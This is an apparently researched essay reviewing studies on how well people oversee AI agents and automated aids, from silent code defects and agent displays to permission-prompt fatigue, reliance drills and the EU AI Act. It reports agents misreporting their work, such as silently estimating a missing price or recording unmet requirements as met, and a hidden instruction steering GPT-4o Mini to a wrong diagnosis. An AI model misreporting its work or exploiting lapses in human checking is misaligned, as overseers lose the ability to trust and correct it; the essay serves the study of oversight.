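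People were better judges of their own effort. They rated their checking at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed a silent defect and 3.49 when they did not. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went to repairing it.

Skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share they fixed also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. This may be because they had practised or because they had learned that some of their earlier work had failed.

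A visible failure may have sharpened people's attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would fit the drivers who watched the road after a swerve and soon went back to their video. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, because the second figure comes from just six people. Another reason for doubt is that participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure had sharpened attention only briefly, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%.

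### A clearer display

Software could make checking easier by showing the agent's work more clearly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this idea, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent works in a web browser and lists its steps next to screenshots of the pages it visits.

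In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Participants found the list of steps long, repetitive, and hard to return to after doing something else.

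The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements followed by the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of this difference. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still get a step wrong.

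For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full display and linked each item to the matching step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

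When people spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6). Both estimates are very uncertain because they come from so few people, and the data on time are also consistent with no difference.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks made people too confident. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. Anyone who relied on the ticks was partly relying on the agent to check its own work, as some of the Python programmers did directly.

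Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. People would be less willing to do that at work, where the agent is meant to do the task for them. Participants in this study and the Python study had no separate task of their own, so a busy person would probably find fewer errors than they did.

### Watching an agent on misleading websites

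An agent on the web also encounters dark patterns, which are designs meant to mislead, such as boxes already ticked to share personal data and questions worded so that people agree by mistake. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human supervision protects against them. Twenty-two people did eight tasks by themselves and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on eight others by watching recordings, which they could pause. Letting a recording play on counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

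People supervising an agent avoided some dark patterns much more often than people working alone. They avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people alone, and trick questions 82% of the time, compared with 45%. They did better on ten of the 16 kinds of dark pattern and worse on two. On the other four, both groups always avoided the trick, although Tang and colleagues count these ties among 14 improvements. People supervising an agent did worst on forced registration, which they avoided 25% of the time, compared with 40% for people alone. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

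Supervision may not explain all of the benefit. Operator had been the best of six agents at avoiding these tricks without help, and it asked for confirmation before sensitive steps. Participants also often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Ending the task counted as avoiding the trick even if they hadn't noticed it, but at work someone would still have to finish the job.

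People took in less of the page when they supervised the agent. When asked about dark patterns, participants said they had noticed none 66% of the time when supervising and 59% of the time when working alone. That difference is small, but the interviews support it. Several people had looked only at the product the agent picked, or only at the tab it opened. One approved the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and decided the bags might be too small. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent made its choices, and eight described switching between its written plan and its actions.

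Monitoring an agent also differs from monitoring a gauge because the person watching mostly sees what the agent selects, whereas the drone pilots chose where to look. The person can therefore watch attentively and still miss a better product one row further down.

### Who catches which errors

People have an advantage when they can compare the agent's results with what they know about the physical world. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, analysed every message between one scientist and a team of AI agents during three X-ray experiments totalling more than 50 hours. A lead agent gave work to other agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results.

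In the third experiment, the measurements were supposed to be as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct but did not check its effect. The scientist saw on a plot that the points were still on a 0.05 mm grid, and one of the agents then found and fixed the fault in the code. The scientist also noticed that the analysis reported crystal orientations where the data had no valid peak, and that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong kind of structure.

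The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, mostly slips such as giving the wrong data folder or a value off by a factor of ten. The agents were good at tracing problems through code and logs, while the scientist was good at noticing results that made no physical sense.

The lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of the errors, depending on the experiment, and caught 41% to 48%, including many of its own. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, but caught someone else's error in 18% of corrections in the first and third experiments and 8% in the second. In all three experiments, the scientist made only one of the repairs. At least two team members took part in 59% to 68% of corrections.

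Luthra and colleagues used AI models to label who had made, caught and fixed each error. When a person checked a sample of the resulting chains of events, they agreed with 62% to 86% of them. The record includes only the errors that somebody caught, so it can't show how many the team missed. A single scientist who knew the subject well is also a poor guide to what other supervisors would catch.

### Hundreds of requests for approval

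Many people supervise coding agents through permission prompts. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. They were more critical when they had something substantial to judge, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presented.

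Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding experiment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline resembles the vigilance decrement, even though a prompt announced every decision. An alarm also prompted the life-support students, and they kept checking. But they dealt with only about twenty faults, and each was a real problem. When nearly every request is routine, people may answer the prompt without reading the command.

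Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, so they support its own product. The testers worked in a test environment where their own files weren't at risk, and people may take more care when they are. Some of the decline could also have occurred because the people who reached 50 prompts had been approving quickly from the start.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

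Earlier usage data suggest that experienced users let agents run without approvals more often, but also interrupt them more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something needs correcting, which is a shift from verification to monitoring.

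The data are consistent with that but don't show that these users catch more errors. Someone who approves each action can redirect the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. People also interrupt for many reasons. In a sample that an AI model classified, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who still use a tool after 750 sessions also probably differ from those who gave up after ten.

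In data from agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when there are many steps, so people may supervise least closely where errors are hardest to find. The figures leave out any later reviews outside Anthropic's systems, which Anthropic cannot see.

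### Fatigue from supervising AI

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, but Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Supervising agents for that long may be tiring. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, which the researchers call "brain fry". Some described mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

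All of this is self-reported. Respondents said whether they had ever had such fatigue, so a single episode would count. The question presented AI as the cause instead of letting people suggest one, and it combined using AI with overseeing it. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) links this fatigue to employee errors and intentions to quit, but a single survey cannot establish which came first. People in demanding jobs may make more mistakes, think more often about leaving and also use more AI. It is still plausible that oversight itself is tiring, because drivers in the hazard-detection experiments also found monitoring hard and stressful.

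### The legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically.

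These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley says took effect on 27 July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by Annex I, which lists EU laws on products such as medical devices.

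An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk, so most of the evidence on agents is only indirectly relevant to the law. But an agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, and the people overseeing it would face many of the same difficulties.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but making oversight possible is easier than making it effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether overseers are effective. The choice of test could decide whether a system passes. The Python programmers would have done well on a checklist, since they could read and run the code, knew that the supplied tests were limited, and made extra checks in 92% of the silent-defect cases. The finding that they fixed 39% of the defects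 came only from planting defects in the code.

The power to stop a system is probably the simplest of these requirements to meet, but it helps only if people use it. All of Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous command, but 86% approved it. Awareness of automation bias may help somewhat. The programmers fixed more defects after seeing the results of their earlier work, even though their confidence barely changed. Practice could also explain that improvement.

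The X-ray experiments are more encouraging. The scientist was an expert, and the agents' results had to make physical sense, so some errors showed up in a plot. A recruiter who oversees an agent that screens applicants has less evidence to check the agent's decisions against. If the agent wrongly rejects a good candidate, the recruiter will probably never find out how well that person would have done the job.

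## What helps people monitor enough without being overloaded?

A recruiter who oversees a screening agent could catch more of its mistakes by rereading every application, but then the agent would save her no time. A useful remedy has to help people catch more errors with the same amount of attention, or show them where they can safely check less.

### Practising with failures

Seeing an automated aid fail seems to affect people more than hearing that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 23 engineering students and a version of the life-support simulation. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid reported all ten faults to half of the students. For the others, it did not report two of the ten, and the experimenter told them which faults they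 had detected.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had heard only the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. When the aid later missed another fault, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the practised students overlooked it. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from one real miss as the others had from practice, but outside a simulator that miss could lead to an accident.

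The students who had practised with misses also checked more. While the aid reported no problem, they opened about 19 readings a minute, against 14 for the others. Checking a third more often adds little work in a simulator, where each check takes a click, but it would add a lot for a programmer who needs two minutes for each one.

Practice with misses made students monitor more while the aid was silent, but it did not make them verify the aid's diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, about three-quarters of the students followed it, whichever training they had received. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which students whose practice included wrong diagnoses later verified diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor more while the aid was silent.

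People may need to practise with every kind of failure they are likely to face. A programmer who has practised finding bugs in an agent's code may still not notice when the agent's report leaves out a failed step. In Muir and Moray's plant experiments, however, distrust of one function spread to others, so the effect of practice may not be so narrow in every system.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that, since practice reduced errors but did not eliminate them. The evidence for this benefit also comes from only one missed fault, and the students took the test on the same day as the training.

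### Planting errors at work

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people during their normal work. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly puts a mistake into the AI's output and sees whether the user rejects it. The model can also make the mistake itself. In one example, a hidden instruction led GPT-4o Mini, which usually answered the question correctly, to name the wrong heart condition and give a plausible reason.

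The drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. Someone who accepts a planted mistake gets a warning at first, and training if it keeps happening. The investigator has to be able to stop the drill before the mistake does any harm, so drills can't be run under real working conditions in nuclear command, for example. Hunter and colleagues also warn that drills could make staff anxious, lead them to reject good advice, or drive them to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

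No one has tested the proposal directly, but Anthropic's experiment with planted commands came close. The experiment revealed a weakness that ordinary approval records could not, but it did not show whether failing such a test makes people more careful. In the vigilance experiments, people who trained with frequent signals later detected more signals, which gives some reason for hope.

A single failed drill is weak evidence that someone monitors poorly, because a person who sensibly checks only some of the AI's outputs will miss some planted errors. An employer would need to decide what share of errors staff should catch, given the stakes and their other work, and then run enough drills to estimate the share they do catch. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones. In the emissions experiment, for example, a drill that planted only wrong digits would have left out the errors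 people were worst at finding.

Drills can also distort trust. If an agent gets 1 action in 100 wrong and the employer plants errors in 2 more, a user who catches everything will see an error rate of 3%. Unless someone tells her afterwards which errors were planted, she will check the agent as if it made three times as many errors as it does.

### Warning people about the error rate

A warning takes only seconds to read, so it would be an easy remedy if it worked. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on 10, all with the same mix of dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI. The table shows how often they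 misclassified images with the mix that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | A general warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
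| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who read that the AI was "20% wrong" did better than those who read nothing, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI's advice. Their results did not differ significantly from those of students who read "80% correct", so the experiment doesn't establish that the "20% wrong" wording works better.

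The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but barely changed them in the third, although the wording was identical. Vicente and Matute still see a benefit in the third experiment once the AI was off. At that point, warned participants did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, while unwarned participants did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

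The information did not seem to make students reject good advice. In the first experiment, all three groups did about equally well on the images where the AI's advice was right. But the task was easy, and people who doubted the AI could check by looking at the cells.

The students who read nothing about accuracy later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they had followed its wrong advice most often. They knew roughly how often it failed but did not use this to work out where. All the errors were on images with one particular mix of cells, so a warning that named the mix would have let people check those 10 images closely and relax about the other 50.

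### Showing when to doubt it

A confidence display is meant to give that more specific warning by attaching a figure to each answer. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, these figures helped people calibrate their trust but did not improve their decisions, according to *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025). The review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit for the joint results of people and AI.

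Showing the AI's confidence may not improve people's answers when they and the AI struggle with the same cases. If the AI is 55% confident and the person would also be right 55% of the time, knowing that the answer is doubtful doesn't help them find a better one. The confidence figure also has to match how often the AI is right. In the betting game, five confident errors left people worse at using the figure long after it had become reliable again.

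Henrique and Santos propose a separate indicator that learns from experience when to trust each member of a team. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses between options based on the details of a case and adjusts its later choices according to how good the earlier ones were. For each case, the algorithm estimates the best answer from the facts, the AI's answer, the person's answer and their provisional joint decision. The indicator marks an opinion as trustworthy if it matches that estimate.

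The algorithm reportedly raised total scores by 10% to 38% when run on records from three earlier studies, which covered speed dating, defendants released before trial, and growths seen in colonoscopies. In the colonoscopy study, doctors working with AI had been right about 85% of the time and the AI alone about 87%. The best version of the algorithm was right about 96% of the time on the same records.

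These gains are probably overestimates. The colonoscopy records contain 8,619 judgements of only 504 videos, and the algorithm received feedback after every judgement, so it may partly have learned to recognise particular growths. Henrique and Santos also tried three versions of the algorithm, and a different one did best on each set of records, so an organisation would have to know in advance which one to use. The version that did best on the defendant records was right only 40% of the time about speed dating, compared with 64% for the human-AI teams.

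The indicator also needs prompt feedback on the outcome of each decision, which is available in a game but often not in hiring. Because it uses the person's own answer, the person would still have to work through the case before seeing its advice, so it might make decisions more accurate without saving any attention. Nobody has yet tested how people respond to it.

### The price of transparency

Showing people what an automated system is doing, and why, should save them from guessing, but it also gives them more to read. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this trade-off with 24 US Army aviators, who did four simulated flying tasks at once. A system automated some of the tasks whenever its estimate of the aviators' workload rose too high. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed that estimate, the thresholds for switching automation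 on and off, and some settings. In the other half, the aviators saw only the automation switching on and off.

The researchers combined ten measures of workload, including ratings, pupil size, heart activity and task scores, into one measure, which was higher with the panel (p = .002). They concluded that transparency increased workload and made the aviators worse at multitasking and watching for warning lights. They advise hiding such information during busy phases of flight.

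The published averages seem to contradict this. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number would mean more workload. With the original signs restored, multitasking efficiency averages about 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it, and the score for warning lights is also slightly better with the panel. The aviators rated their own workload at about 61 out of 100 both with and without the panel. Either the table or the conclusion has the direction wrong, so the study is weak evidence that transparency adds to workload.

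More information can do harm in other ways. Vicente and Matute note that some experiments found explanations reduced over-reliance on AI, while others found they increased it. The checklist of an agent's work described in the previous section seemed to make people more confident in wrong answers. Letting people open the details when they doubt something would reduce how much they have to read, but it would not help them catch errors they have no reason to suspect.

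### Repairing trust after an error

Designers may want to win back people's trust after an AI makes a mistake. Henrique and Santos describe a 2019 model by de Visser and colleagues in which a machine repairs damaged trust with apologies, denials and promises, and lowers excessive trust with warnings. Later experiments by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves confirmed that such messages affect trust.

But trust is calibrated only if it matches how reliable the AI now is, and an apology does not make the next error less likely. Suppose one error has raised the programmer's estimate of her agent's error rate just enough to make checking worthwhile. If the agent apologises and she stops checking, she trusts it again without any better reason to, and may let through an error she would have caught by checking.

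An explanation can help more if it is true and specific. If the agent renamed a field because it had read an outdated description of the database, the person monitoring it can check its other changes that relied on that description and worry less about the rest. But a language model can also give a convincing explanation that is wrong. One robot's explanation brought trust ratings almost back to normal, but those ratings don't measure whether people became better at predicting the robot's next failure.

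A visible fix gives the best grounds for renewed trust, because it can lower the error rate. The programmer can rerun the task that failed and try two or three similar ones. This takes a few minutes and gives her evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account. To test whether any of these repairs restores calibrated trust, an experiment would have to fix the fault for some participants and only claim to have fixed it for others. A good repair would reduce checking only in the first group.

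### Shifting and sharing the work

If people stop monitoring when they are busy, a system could take over some of their tasks as the load rises and hand them back when it falls. In some of the aviators' sessions, the system switched automation on and off by itself, and in others it only suggested a change and the aviator decided.

When aviators decided whether to use automation, they spent about 13% of their looking time on the fuel task while it was automated, compared with 26% when the system decided. They also scored 0.84 out of 1 on questions about what was going on, compared with 0.64. Their combined workload did not differ significantly. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend asking for the person's consent before automating, except in emergencies.

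There is reason for some caution about both benefits. One question was which tasks had recently been automated, and that is easier to answer for someone who pressed the switch. The automation also scored only about 80% of full marks on its tasks, so looking at it less was not necessarily better. The researchers treat the extra looks as over-monitoring, but they did not establish how much monitoring the automation needed.

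Several people can also share the monitoring. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 40%, together they catch 64%, barely more than one careful person would catch alone. This risk is real, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Taking turns avoids this kind of relaxing, since only one person is responsible at any moment. It also gives each person time off, and Mackworth found that a half-hour break helps.

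### Making someone answerable

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify accepting the AI's work. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) tested this in six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees. It defines AI complacency as deliberately not checking the AI's output, a narrower definition than monitoring less than the stakes warrant.

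In one experiment, participants imagined working at a marketing agency that used AI to write four social media posts for a clothes shop. The client wanted each post to mention the opening hours, a collection service and free delivery on orders over $50. In the high-accountability version, participants read that they were responsible for checking everything the AI wrote before it went to their manager. People with less accountability were more complacent and more likely to approve posts containing errors.

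The other experiments looked at working conditions. A complex task combined with a heavy workload strengthened the effect of low accountability. When people did interdependent work, complacency reduced their willingness to check the AI even further, perhaps because each assumed someone else would do it. Holding people responsible for the result, rather than for following the right procedure, weakened the link between complacency and a tendency to accept wrong output.

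That last finding fits the life-support experiments, where some students followed the checking procedure and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. But Le and Kunz used imagined jobs and partly measured what people were willing or inclined to do, so the effects on errors in a real job may be smaller.

Accountability also takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources alongside an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent but took longer. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that AI can produce another output at very little cost, while real accountability requires someone to attend to each case. If an agent makes 200 changes a day and each takes 2 minutes to check, checking them all takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If an employer holds the programmer responsible for every change but gives her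 no time to check them, she will probably either neglect her payment page or approve changes she hasn't read.

### Whether to fight distrust or overreliance first

Some of these remedies make people doubt an AI more, and others make them more willing to use it. Researchers disagree about whether too little trust or too much is the more urgent problem. Le and Kunz observe that earlier research on bias in how people deal with AI mostly tried to overcome aversion, so that more people would adopt it. They think this research neglected a later danger, that people stop checking the AI once they have adopted it.

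The argument for tackling aversion first is that people lose more by avoiding AI as it improves, and that aversion can last indefinitely because people who refuse to use a system never see it get better. The recruiters with the perfect AI lost accuracy only because they doubted it unnecessarily.

One reason to address overreliance first is that the resulting errors affect patients, customers and applicants who had no say. Overreliance may also weaken people's ability to notice those errors. A researcher reports in Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* that systems that gave direct answers, instead of helping people think, were associated with growing reliance. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

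Whether it does more damage to accept everything an AI says or to refuse to use it depends on how accurate the person is alone. Suppose an AI gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. Someone who accepts every answer makes 10 errors. Someone who refuses to use the AI makes 20 if they are right 80% of the time alone, but only 5 if they are right 95% of the time. If the AI improves until it gets only 2 in 100 wrong, refusing it is worse for both people. That favours reducing people's aversion to AI in the long run, as long as the errors don't become more serious. But people tend to give a better AI more important work, and two errors in medical diagnoses can do more harm than ten in social media posts.

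Encouraging people to trust or doubt an AI in general also affects them differently. Vicente and Matute's students could see the cells, so those who read about the error rate could reject bad advice and keep the good. The recruiters often couldn't tell which candidates were good at maths, and many of the recommendations they doubted were correct. Learning which kinds of candidate the AI misjudged would probably have helped them more than a warning that it was often wrong.
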